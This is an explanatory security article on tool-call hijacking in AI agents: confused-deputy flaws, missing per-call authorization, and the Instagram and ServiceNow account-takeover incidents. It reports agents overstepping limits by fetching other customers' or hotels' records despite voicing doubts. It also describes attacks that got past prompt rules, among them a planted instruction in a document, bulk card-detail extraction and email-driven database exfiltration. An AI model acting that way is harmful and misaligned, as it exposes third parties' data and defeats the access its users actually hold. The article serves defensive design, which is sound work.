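# Tool-call hijacking in authenticated agent sessions: tying permissions to the verified user and re-authenticating on account switches

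## Sessions, identities and tool calls

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. Shops, banks and employers use agents to answer questions about orders, balances or holiday leave, and to change records on request. The agent's software usually has its own credential, which often opens every customer's record because the agent has to serve all of them. The person in the conversation, however, has logged in to one account. Tool-call hijacking means steering the agent to act on an account that the logged-in person has no right to use.

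In a hypothetical online shop, Ana is logged in and owns account 1001, and another customer, Ben, owns account 2002. The shop's support agent can look up orders, change delivery addresses and issue refunds, all with a single service credential that can change both accounts. Ana asks the agent to change the address on account 2002. Her login is genuine and the agent's credential is valid for Ben's record, so whether his address changes depends only on whether any software between Ana's message and the database compares 2002 with the account she logged in to.

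### Authentication, authorization and the session

The shop must decide separately who Ana is and what she may do. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication as proof that a person possesses and controls an authenticator (a password, a phone, a security key) bound to an account. To authorize is to decide to grant access. Ana's password establishes who she is for the whole visit, but the shop must decide whether to authorize each action, and a correct decision about account 1001 implies nothing about account 2002. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls authentication necessary but insufficient because an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request.

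A session is the period during which a system treats incoming messages as coming from one authenticated person, so that the person doesn't have to enter a password for every request. NIST's *Session Management* describes the mechanism. At login the service issues a random secret of at least 64 bits, and Ana's browser presents it with each later request, usually in a cookie. The cookie should hold only an opaque string, so the facts about the login stay in the service's own records. The service limits both the total length of the session and how long it can stay inactive. Re-authentication, in which Ana proves her identity again, resets both limits.

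A principal is a person or organisation on whose authority someone or something acts. The verified principal is the one whose identity the system, not the model, has confirmed for the current session. In the shop, that is Ana, and the session ties her messages to account 1001. The session does not interpret those messages, so one about Ben's order carries the same proof of identity as one about her own. NIST also warns services not to treat an access token, which lets an application act on a user's behalf, as a sign that the user is present, because the token may remain valid long after the user has left.

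### From a sentence to a change in the database

A language model produces only text. A tool call is text in a fixed format that asks software to run a named function with given arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model the user's message with a list of available functions. The model returns a tool call. The application's code runs the function with the arguments from the call, then sends the output back to the model, which writes a reply or requests more calls.

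For Ana's request, the model might return the function name "change address" with two arguments, account 2002 and a new street. Ben's record changes only when the application runs the function with those arguments under the service credential.

The number 2002 went from Ana's sentence to the database through the model, but the application could have supplied this argument instead. OpenAI's examples of tools include account lookup by user ID and refunds for lost orders, but the same guide advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. In its example, a refund function has no order number parameter because the application's code supplies the number. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work. It also has a security benefit, because users cannot influence an argument through the model if the model does not supply it.

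Most tool definitions check only the form of an argument. A schema can require a four-digit account number, for example, and 2002 passes. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes two controls that developers often conflate. Capability gating decides which tools an agent may use. Per-call authorization decides, outside the model, whether a call with its actual argument values is allowed for the verified principal. If the shop's agent can change addresses but not delete products, its capability gating is sensible, but Ben's address is still exposed. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three widely known kits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that all three have capability gating by default but none has a mandatory check on argument values. Developers can add that check if they know it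 is missing.

The model itself may not notice a hijacked tool call. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever is instructing them. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat the model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself.

### Four identities in one request

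Ana's single message involves four identities, and a system can lose track of any of them.

| Identity | In the example | What establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified principal | Ana | Her login and the session that followed |
| Claimed identity | Whoever Ana says she is, perhaps Ben | Only the words in the chat |
| Owner of the target account | Ben | The shop's customer records |
| Service identity | The support agent's own account | The credential that the software attaches to the call |

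The target account is the account that a tool call would read or change. In nearly every honest conversation, the verified principal owns that account and is who they claim to be. A developer can therefore treat the account owner, the verified principal and the claimed identity as one person and find no fault when testing the agent on ordinary customers, because the three differ only when someone asks about another account.

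Claimed identity is the easiest kind to mistake for a stronger one. NIST defines it, for people enrolling for an account, as a declaration of unvalidated and unverified attributes. In a chat, the model receives this declaration in the same stream of text as everything else it processes. Even a detailed and plausible declaration has no connection to the session record.

When the agent's software calls the order database under the service identity, the database correctly authenticates the support agent but may receive nothing that identifies Ana. The log then shows that the support agent changed account 2002. Surapani and colleagues locate the authorization gap in the possible separation of the actor that chooses an action, the user who asked for it, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. One way to keep the user and the agent linked is a delegated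 token, a short-lived credential that records both.

### Neither planted text nor a stolen login

Tool-call hijacking means steering an agent's tool calls to a target account that the verified principal has no right to use, even if the calls only read data. The definition depends on the principal's rights, which can't be determined from the wording of the request. The same call could be legitimate if Ben had recorded an access grant, a permission that lets Ana act on his account under her own login. If Ana gives Ben's account number by mistake, the result for him may be just as bad as if she had done it deliberately.

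Much of the literature on agent security concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent later processes. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines it by two conditions: the instruction comes from a source that the system has not authenticated, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Its example is an agent that summarises customer emails and reads one containing an order to send out all customer data. Ana's request meets neither condition, because she is authenticated and changing Ben's address is the task she set. A filter that searches outside documents for planted commands would therefore not detect it.

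Ana could also write a message that tries to override the shop's instructions to its agent, which Siu and colleagues class as direct prompt injection. Tool-call hijacking can use prompt injection but does not require it; where no check exists, a polite request may be enough. In both cases, the attack takes effect through the tool call. Mellafe Zuvic studies an adversary who controls content that the agent processes, and argues that a check on the tool call works the same way whatever caused the model to propose the call.

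"Hijacking" also has an older meaning. NIST defines a session hijack attack as one in which an attacker gets between a user and a service after a successful login and poses as that user. If someone stole Ben's session cookie, the shop would treat them as Ben, and a comparison of account 2002 with the session would find a match. The remedies therefore protect the session secret, for example by encrypting connections or tying secrets to one device. They do not help against Ana, because she is using her own session and her cookie has not been stolen. The fault is in what the agent does based on that session.

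### The confused deputy

In computer security, this kind of fault is called the confused deputy problem: someone gets a program to use its own wider authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. To collect statistics on which language features people used, the company gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX, which held both the statistics file and the billing file. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and let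 it overwrite the billing information.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse file names outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse files in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but someone would then have to edit the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the licence.

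The underlying trouble, in Hardy's account, was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who started it and the licence from Tymshare, and had no way to express which of them it meant to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between them, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred what he called capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies one object and carries permission to use it, so the customer would hand over access to a particular output file rather than a name. (Despite the shared word, capability gating is a much coarser thing. It hands the agent a whole tool, with every account that the tool can reach.)

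The shop's agent corresponds to the compiler, its service credential to the licence, and account number 2002 to the name of the billing file. Surapani and colleagues note that, unlike the compiler, a language model makes probabilistic choices, and that authority in an agent system passes through more intermediaries. They add that in agents the hostile request arrives inside a document or a tool's output rather than explicitly. That describes prompt injection well, but Ana's case is closer to Hardy's original, where the customer asked directly.

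### Broken object-level authorization

Web developers know the same failure from a simpler setting. Suppose the shop's website shows Ana her invoice at an address that ends in 1001. She changes the ending to 2002 and Ben's invoice appears. The site has checked that she is logged in and that customers may view invoices, but not that this invoice is hers. This flaw is called broken object-level authorization or, in older usage, insecure direct object reference. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* describes it as replacing the ID of one's own resource with the ID of another user's resource, and notes that sequential IDs make the problem worse. *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key*, an entry in the CWE catalogue of software weaknesses, adds that the attacker would probably have to be an authenticated user.

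The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Preventing web application access control abuse*, a joint advisory with two US agencies, warns that the flaw lets attackers read, modify or delete data. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency and one of the two, reported that attackers often exploit it and have compromised the personal, financial and health information of millions of people.

An agent can have the same flaw, triggered by a sentence instead of an edited address, and the flaw can be harder to fix. Code behind a web page normally receives the session and the record number together, so a developer who forgot the comparison can add it in a line or two. A service behind an agent's tool may receive only the record number and the agent's credential, with nothing that identifies Ana. Surapani and colleagues observe that a check at the service can often identify only the credential's holder.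 In that case, either the agent's own software must make the comparison before it calls the service, or the call must include Ana's identity.

### The condition in symbols

Siu and colleagues state the confused deputy as a condition on permissions. It holds when an action a_t accesses a resource s_target and

(s_user, s_target) ∉ R, but (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R.

The letter t numbers the steps of the agent's work, and a_t is the action at step t, such as a tool call. R is the set of permissions the system recognises, written as ordered pairs. A pair (x, y) is in R (∈) if x may access or influence y, and is not in R (∉) otherwise. The definition requires s_user, the user who set the task, to belong to S_auth,t, the set of sources authenticated at step t. The agent, which has its own permissions, is s_agent. In the paper's example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks for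 everyone's salary, and the agent, which may open it, runs the query.

In the shop, R contains (support agent, account 2002) but not (Ana, account 2002), so the condition holds once the agent changes Ben's address for Ana. The condition works only if R lists each account separately. If R had a single entry for "the customer database", Ana would need permission to use it for her own orders, and the condition would fail to detect her access to Ben's data.

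Siu and colleagues classify this fault as a violation of source authorization, but their formal test for that property checks only whether an instruction came from an authenticated source, and Ana's did. Data isolation is the part of their security definition that would stop her. It requires R to permit each flow of information from its source to its destination. The account number and new address come from Ana, and R contains no pair from Ana to account 2002.

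*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) offers a slightly finer definition. It replaces the single permission with a pair (o, r), an object and a right over it, and sets four requirements: the user lacks the pair, the deputy has it, the user sends a request, and the deputy exercises the right as a consequence of that request. The last requirement excludes coincidences, such as a scheduled job that updates Ben's account while Ana is chatting. The pair matters when a user has only some rights over an object. If Ben has let Ana see his orders but not change them, a permission that only links Ana to account 2002 would also allow a refund. When (account 2002, read) and (account 2002, refund) are separate entries, the refund still counts as a confused deputy's act.

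## How a logged-in user reaches someone else's account

When Ana asks the agent to change the delivery address on account 2002, the shop has good evidence of who she is, but the request no longer includes that evidence when it reaches the order database. The table shows how her request moves through a shop whose agent has a single service credential.

| Component | What it holds about the user | What it passes on |
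|---|---|---|
| Login | Proof that the person controls Ana's password | A session secret for her browser |
| Session | A record that ties the secret to Ana and account 1001 | Her message, linked to that record |
| Model context | At most a sentence that names Ana, among many other sentences | A tool call with account 2002 and a new street |
| Tool dispatcher | Nothing in the tool call, though the session record is within reach | The same arguments, to the function that changes addresses |
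| Service credential | The support agent's identity | A request in the support agent's name |
| Database | The support agent's identity | Ben's record with a new address |

### Where Ana's identity drops out

Up to and including the session, the shop works like any other website, although in a group thread an agent may already confuse one user with another at this point. The application then assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model receives. It consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the list of tools and the conversation so far. Some developers add a line that names the customer, but that line is only text, and Ana can add text to the context too by typing a message. The session record holds her identity as a value that code can compare with another value.

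In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model is a worse deputy than Hardy's compiler because it receives instructions and data through one channel. Older remedies assumed that the deputy could reliably tell the two apart.

The tool dispatcher is the code that matches a tool call to a function and runs it. Mellafe Zuvic found that in LangChain and LlamaIndex, the dispatcher looks up the function by name and runs it with the model's arguments, and by default no code checks their values against a policy first. The dispatcher is usually part of the same application that holds Ana's session, so a developer could easily add code here to compare 2002 with 1001. Without that code, the function receives only the model's arguments, not Ana's identity.

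The function then attaches the service credential. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a widely used list of risks in language model applications, describes a tool that should work for one user but connects to a document store with a privileged account that can open everyone's files. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency ranks third in the list's 2026 edition.

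The more agents a task passes through, the more chances there are for the user's limits to be lost. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user allows an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message asks for a payment, and the agent forwards the task to a finance agent without passing on the user's read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and cannot detect that the request exceeds what the user allowed.

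Ana can bring another person's account into such a system in several ways, each of which depends on a different missing check.

### An account number that the model fills in

In the simplest route, which Ana's request takes, the tool accepts an account number as an argument, and no code checks that number against the session.

In *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem*, the security company Quarkslab describes a small medical assistant it built to show how a logged-in user can reach someone else's records. Patient 1 logged in and asked for another patient's history, and the assistant supplied it. The chat page required a login, but the function that fetched the records took only a patient number as input. The demonstration used a model from early 2024, so it is weak evidence about whether a current model would forward such a request to the function, but the function would have returned the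 record whichever model called it.

A developer can also write a check that is correct and still too wide. Baig and colleagues studied a system that serves many hotels, in which one user may have rights to several hotels but be working in only one. The tool takes a hotel number, and the server confirms that the user has rights to that hotel. The records within the agent's reach in any conversation are then

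Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over all t in E(p),

where p is the user, E(p) is the set of hotels to which p has rights, and Rows(t) is the set of records of hotel t. In other words, the agent can reach everything that the user may ever see, whatever the user is doing at the moment.

Baig and colleagues gave agents an ordinary-sounding business reason to look at a second hotel. The agents made the call in 26 of 41 trials, and the server answered all 26. Some agents remarked that they might lack authorization but fetched the data anyway. Strictly speaking, this is not tool-call hijacking, because the user had rights to both hotels. Checking the user's rights to the account would have been enough for Ana, who has only one. That check protects much less when the user is an accountant with forty clients and someone has planted text in a document that the agent reads.

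### An order or ticket number that belongs to someone else

Suppose the shop removes the account number from all its tools and takes it from the session instead. Ana can still ask for a refund on one of Ben's orders, because the order number has to come from the conversation. To stop her, the shop has to look up who owns the order and compare the owner with the verified principal. This check is a little more work than comparing two account numbers. It is also easier to forget, since an order number looks like a detail of the task rather than a claim about identity.

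*The Tool-Call Authorization Layer Nobody Wrote* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, describes a support agent that can refund any order number a customer claims as their own. The post suggests that a team list every tool, every kind of user and the argument values that each kind of user may pass. It predicts that most of the resulting combinations will include a permission that nobody would have granted if asked.

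In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the security company Tenable tried this route on a travel agent it had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents without writing code. Tenable gave the agent restrictive instructions and access to a file of invented customers and card details. To keep customers from seeing more than one booking at a time, Tenable chose an action that fetches one item instead of several. A tester then asked for reservations 23 to 25. The agent ran the action once for each number and returned the card details of all three customers. The action limited each call to one record, but it didn't restrict whose record the agent could fetch or how many calls it could make.

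Tenable also got the agent to cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, because the permission to edit a booking covered the price field. An ownership check would not have prevented this, since customers own their bookings. Changing a trip's dates and changing its price need separate permissions, as do reading and refunding an order.

### A search that returns many people's records

Some tools take a search term and return every matching record, and the developer relies on the model to show Ana only her own. Because no code limits the results to the verified user before they enter the context, Ben's record can end up in the reply or in the arguments of a later tool call.

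*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, has a scenario with this design. A support agent receives case files that mix shareable and restricted customer records and must itself decide which fields to withhold. In one task, the request for the complete file is framed as coming from a regulator.

In 2025, researchers obtained whole customer databases from an agent of this kind. According to their account, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, they built a replica of one of Microsoft's showcase agents for Copilot Studio and got it to name its data sources and tools. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reports that one researcher, Sharbat, then sent the agent a series of emails, and it mailed back the contents of a customer database. Mitchell (2025) reports in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out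 Complete Salesforce Records* that Microsoft has since patched the problem. Sharbat's case is more extreme than Ana's because he needed only an email to reach the agent. He pointed out that developers often filter a model's inputs and outputs, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools".

### A claimed relationship or a second identity

Ana might say that Ben is her husband and has asked her to change the address, or she might say halfway through the conversation that she is Ben. If the agent accepts either statement, it fills in Ben's account number and the rest proceeds as before. Her message alone can't establish that she has access to Ben's account or that Ben is now the person typing, so the first claim requires a search for an access grant from Ben and the second requires proof of identity.

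In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) sort failed conversations from τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and shop customers, into 16 kinds of failure. One kind is disclosing information across accounts after the user changes identity. In their example, the user gives a different name and email address partway through the conversation. The agent, which runs on GPT 5.2, says it has authenticated that account and lists the contents of two orders. When the user then gives a third name, the agent refuses because it can't serve a different person in the same conversation, a rule it had broken one turn earlier.

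The user in that conversation was a simulation that no longer followed its assigned role, not an attacker. The shop in the benchmark also accepts an email address as sufficient identification, though other people often know it. Requiring stronger proof of identity before the switch would have prevented this disclosure, but credentials and context left over from the first customer can cause problems even after a proper switch.

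### "Verification" by name and postcode

Many call centres ask for a name, a postcode or a recent order before they discuss an account, and developers have built agents that do the same. The customer types the facts, a lookup tool finds a matching record, and the agent treats that record as the customer's own. This does not authenticate the customer in NIST's sense, because it shows only that they know some facts about an account.

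The details a user gives to identify themselves may fit more than one person. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, has a lookup tool that returns the first customer with a given name and postcode. No two customers in its shop share both, so ordinary runs never expose the fault. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 of the benchmark's tasks. The simulated customers were all honest, but when the lookup returned the added customer first, 13 older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations and revealed the other customer's data in more than 90%. Two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations.

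Zhao and colleagues then compared four versions of the lookup. The figures below are for the 13 older agents and for customers who could give their street if asked. Each figure is an average over runs with the other customer stored before the right one and runs with the other customer stored after.

| What the lookup returns | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data revealed | Task completed |
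|---|---|---|---|
| The first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with the street partly masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| No record until the customer's street matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

With only one customer of that name, the agents completed 66.0% of tasks, so asking for the street did not lower the completion rate. Returning every match made mistaken changes rarer, but the agents then read both profiles and often repeated details from the wrong one, the same problem as with searches. When addresses were masked, agents read them out so that the customer could choose, and in nearly two thirds of the conversations where it could be measured, they named the other customer's street. (The table's column for revealed data does not count a street name alone.) Lookups that silently return one match seem to be rarer outside benchmarks. Zhao and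 colleagues examined the code of 418 lookup tools and found four clear cases, three of them in benchmarks.

The street check prevents mix-ups between honest customers. It does little against Ana if she has seen a parcel addressed to Ben, because the label carries his name, street and postcode. Zhao and colleagues point out that this kind of lookup works for anyone who knows the detail, so a real service still needs authentication. The shop also doesn't need to ask Ana these questions, because her session already provides strong evidence of who she is. An agent that identifies her again from the chat replaces that evidence with weaker evidence that she can choose.

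### Two readings of one address

*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) summarises De Ceukelaire's talk at the DEF CON security conference about tests on these agents. It was published in September 2026 by Intigriti, which runs programmes in which firms pay for reports of security flaws. The tests earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends, without the usual scanning software.

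Some agents chose the customer's account from the sender address shown in an email, which a sender can fake. Telephone systems asked for a booking reference, a billing postcode or the last four digits of a US Social Security number. Four digits allow only 10,000 combinations, and an attacker took over one account by guessing them. In another case, text that the attacker had written into an email appeared in the support system as an earlier approval by the company's staff, so the agent refunded $4,200.

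In the finding closest to Ana's case, the attacker logged in as themselves and still received the victim's profile because two components parsed the same email address differently. The mail system correctly identified it as the attacker's address. The agent passed the address on unchanged, and the profile lookup service extracted the victim's address from it.

That system had a check, but it applied to one reading of the address while the lookup used another. With incoming email, the mail system likewise verified one sender address while the agent used a different one to select the account. A comparison in the dispatcher is only as reliable as the value it compares. If the shop identifies Ana once, at login, and then uses the internal account number from her session, later components have no address to misread. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire name none of the companies and give no failure rate, so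 their account shows that such flaws exist in live services but not how common they are.

### Why a system prompt is not an access control

The simplest remedy, and a very common one, is a line in the system prompt that tells the agent to help only the logged-in customer. This changes what models do. Baig and colleagues repeated their hotel test with such a rule in the prompt. Agents based on Claude had fetched the second hotel's data in all 18 trials without the rule, but did so in none of 18 with it. Three GPT-5.6 models refused with and without the rule. In total, the agents broke the rule in 0 of the 33 trials that included it.

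The result is an estimate of a rate, however. When a failure occurs in 0 of n trials, the upper end of the 95% interval that Baig and colleagues use is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96,

which for n = 33 gives 3.84 / 36.84, or about 10%. Three hundred clean trials would bring the bound down to 1.3%, and no number of trials would bring it to zero. The estimate also holds only for the models, the wording and the requests in the test. Quarkslab added a similar line to its medical assistant, and the direct request for another patient's history stopped working. The testers then gave the assistant a document with a planted instruction to fetch the same history for a study, and it complied.

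An access control is code that refuses a forbidden call regardless of why the model made it. The line in the prompt is just another input to the model. tianpan.co calls it "a polite request to a non-deterministic process". Warnings in a tool's description likewise make a call less likely, but the dispatcher will still run it if the model makes it.

A model also has to be told who the logged-in customer is before it can limit its help to that person. If a shop leaves Ana's identity out of the context, the model has to infer it from the conversation, where Ana can say that she is Ben. The instruction to help only the logged-in customer is still worth including, because it produces polite refusals and fewer pointless tool calls.

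### When the back end checks ownership

A developer might object that none of this matters if the services behind the agent check permissions themselves. If the order service checks every request against the permissions of the customer the agent is serving, the model will get an error each time it requests account 2002. On this view, the model's mistake is no more dangerous than a customer editing a web address on a site with proper checks.

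The objection is right about Ana's request, and the tests support it. Quarkslab made the function that fetches records check the requested patient number against the session, then went back to the weaker prompt, and the planted instruction failed. A second version of the function doesn't take a patient number as an argument and reads it from the session instead. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* describes a similar contrast with an assistant that answers employees' questions about pay. When Okta set the agent up as an ordinary service, it could read every salary in the company and change anyone's pay. When Okta gave the agent its own identity, the system denied the identical request. Okta sells identity software and ran the test itself, but the result is what one would expect.

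The objection doesn't hold when the agent connects through a single service credential, because the order service can't tell that the request comes from Ana. Its ownership check would therefore approve the change to account 2002. Connecting an agent this way can remove the protection of careful back-end permissions, even ones tested for years behind a website. The identity that reaches the back end must also come from somewhere the agent cannot alter. In some of Baig and colleagues' trials, agents with write access changed the file that recorded which hotel they were working for.

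tianpan.co raises a further doubt: when an agent acts on planted text, the user is not really the one making the request, so a check on the user's rights may approve something the user never wanted. That is a real gap, but it concerns Ana's own account. A planted instruction could still cancel her orders while the ownership check passes. It could not reach Ben's.

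## Two failures in deployed systems: Instagram account recovery and ServiceNow account linking

Ana had logged in to her own account before she asked about Ben's. Two failures in deployed systems were more basic, because the software acted on an account for someone who had not proved any connection to it. In 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts, possibly thousands, through an AI-assisted recovery tool. In 2025, a security researcher found a similar weakness in ServiceNow, a platform that large organisations use for IT requests and other internal work. Anyone who knew an employee's email address could chat with the platform as that employee.

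### What Meta reported

The main official source on the Instagram takeovers is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter from Instagram's owner to the attorney general of Nebraska. It concerns High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their accounts. A user could ask the tool to email them a password reset link, and the system should have rejected any address not already on the account. According to Meta, a bug kept the system from properly comparing the address the person supplied with the one on the account, so it sent the link to the supplied address. That person could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

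An account's owner and an attacker would have made almost the same request, giving a username and an email address. The requests differed in whether that address matched the one in Instagram's records, which the system did not reliably check.

Meta says it discovered the vulnerability on May 31. Its filing in Maine lists April 17 as the date of the incident, so the first unauthorised access may have come more than six weeks earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that Telegram users had discussed the method since March, the month in which Meta announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts. Those discussions don't prove that anyone had used the method before April 17.

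The Maine filing gives a total of 20,225 people. This number is a maximum, although *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, an article in the newsletter This Week in Security, treats it as a minimum. Meta told Nebraska that its figure of 37 for that state was an upper bound. The company had counted users without 2FA whose passwords someone had reset through the tool and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Some of these users may have recovered their own accounts. SecurityWeek applies the same caveat to the full total.

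Under Meta's definition, the count excludes accounts where an attacker reset the password but 2FA then blocked the login, so there may have been more wrongful password resets than takeovers. Meta also said it did not know what personal information the attackers had seen, if any, although a stolen account would have given them access to private messages, contact details and linked services.

### What the attackers' videos show

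The attackers, who shared videos and screenshots on Telegram, are the source for the chatbot conversation, which Meta's letter does not describe. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* was the first news report about these posts. Schneier's *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot* (2026) reproduces TechCrunch's step-by-step account of one video.

The attacker used a VPN to make their connection appear to come from near the target account's owner. They then opened a chat with Meta's AI support assistant and asked it to add a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a verification code to the new address, the attacker entered the code in the chat, and a button for resetting the password appeared.

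The code went to a mailbox the attacker chose, so it proved only that the attacker controlled that mailbox, not that they owned the Instagram account. The location was also weak evidence. An unfamiliar location can be a reason to distrust a login, but a familiar one doesn't prove identity, because many people live near the owner and anyone else can use a VPN to appear nearby.

According to Krebs on Security (2026), attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also claimed to have taken short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta confirmed the Obama White House hack but disputed that the attackers had used this method, so the best-known victim may not be an example of the flaw.

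### Did the chatbot fail, or the code behind it?

Most reporters described a chatbot that gave attackers access to accounts because they asked for it. *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (Khaleej Times, 2026), which carries reporting by Reuters, cites experts who said that attackers had persuaded the chatbot, a method they classed as prompt injection. Meta instead said that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path".

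These explanations imply different fixes. If the cause was that the chatbot was too easily deceived, Meta could train the model to refuse doubtful requests more often, give it stricter instructions or send those requests to a person. If the cause was a missing comparison, Meta has to add it to the code that sends the reset link, and how easily the model can be deceived matters much less.

The two explanations are compatible, however. The chatbot may have collected an email address and passed it on, as its designers intended, while the code that received the address failed to check it. Meta's letter supports this reading. The company says it removed the faulty path from production by disabling the tool, so the chatbot evidently led to that path, even if the two were separate.

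Some of Meta's critics also blamed the system around the model, and their criticisms would apply even if the model had followed its instructions perfectly. Willison (2026), a software developer, thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection and that Meta's mistake was letting a support bot complete an entire account recovery. In the Reuters report, Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift said Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

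The missing check is the better explanation. The attackers in the videos did not need to override the chatbot's instructions, because a locked-out owner might make the same request. The message alone could not show any model whether the new address belonged to the owner, and a stricter model would also have turned away honest people. Meta does have an interest in separating the bug from its AI product, and it declined to give Reuters more details. Even so, a comparison in code would have stopped a request with the wrong address, regardless of the model's output.

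Human staff might not have done better. The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity before changing the address, but Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can also talk human support employees into giving them access. A check in code would protect an account from mistakes by either a human or an AI agent.

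Meta and the reporters also describe slightly different actions. In Meta's letter, the system sends a reset link to an address that is not on the account. In the videos, the attacker first asks the assistant to add a new address. If Meta compared addresses before each password reset but still let the tool add an address without proof of ownership, an attacker could add their own address first and then pass the check. The system therefore needs proof before it changes the address as well as before it resets the password. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* suggests sending a confirmation to the original address or to a device the owner has already verified.

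### Conflicting reports about 2FA and the repair

The Decoder also states that the attackers bypassed 2FA, and Engadget attributes a similar claim to security researchers. The claim appears in the headline of *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026), a post on The CyberSec Guru, an anonymous blog that The Decoder cites repeatedly. But Meta says that an attacker could log in only where the owner had not enabled 2FA. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released one of the videos also said that their method had failed against every account with multi-factor authentication (MFA), the broader term for requiring more than one kind of proof. Their agreement with Meta is good evidence that 2FA blocked this method, because the hackers had a reason to exaggerate their success and Meta had a reason to play it down.

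The emailed code may explain some of the confusion. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, writes that the new email address allowed the hackers to complete two-factor authentication. But a code sent to an address the attacker has just supplied is not a second factor for the owner's account. Meta's total of 20,225 cannot settle the matter, because the company counted only accounts without 2FA.

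The sources also disagree about when Meta repaired the flaw. The Decoder dates an emergency fix to the evening of Friday, May 29, a claim that comes from the same anonymous blog. Meta says it identified the attacks on May 31 and disabled the tool that day. Meta's date is more credible because the company gave it to a state attorney general in a signed letter and had no obvious reason to make its response look slower than it was.

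It is harder to establish when the takeovers stopped. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said on June 1 that the company had resolved the issue. On June 2, more users reported losing access to their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web, which cited TechCrunch. The CyberSec Guru relayed a claim that Meta had only hidden the feature from the app and left the underlying function accessible. Meta's statement that it removed the path from production contradicts that claim. The people who lost access on June 2 might have been victims of another flaw, or might have noticed an earlier takeover late, but the published evidence does not show which.

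Meta disabled the tool and cancelled all existing reset links from the faulty path. It required authentication before anyone could use the affected accounts again, and it told their owners to choose new passwords. It promised to repair the check on email addresses before relaunching the tool, but gave no date for the relaunch. It also began reviewing similar recovery systems across its platforms. No lawsuit or regulatory action over the takeovers appears to have become public.

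### ServiceNow: a shared secret and an email address

Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chatbot, can order equipment or file a support ticket for an employee. Companies can connect it to outside chat services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, so employees can use it without logging in to ServiceNow directly. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found a flaw in some of these connections and named the attack that exploits it BodySnatcher.

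AppOmni explains that ServiceNow must identify the outside service and the ServiceNow user behind each message that arrives this way. In the connections that Costello studied, the outside service identifies itself with a fixed secret, much like a password. A feature called auto-linking then matches the person in the outside chat to a ServiceNow account, and the conversation continues with that account's permissions. This can be safe if the outside service has properly authenticated its users and nobody else knows the secret.

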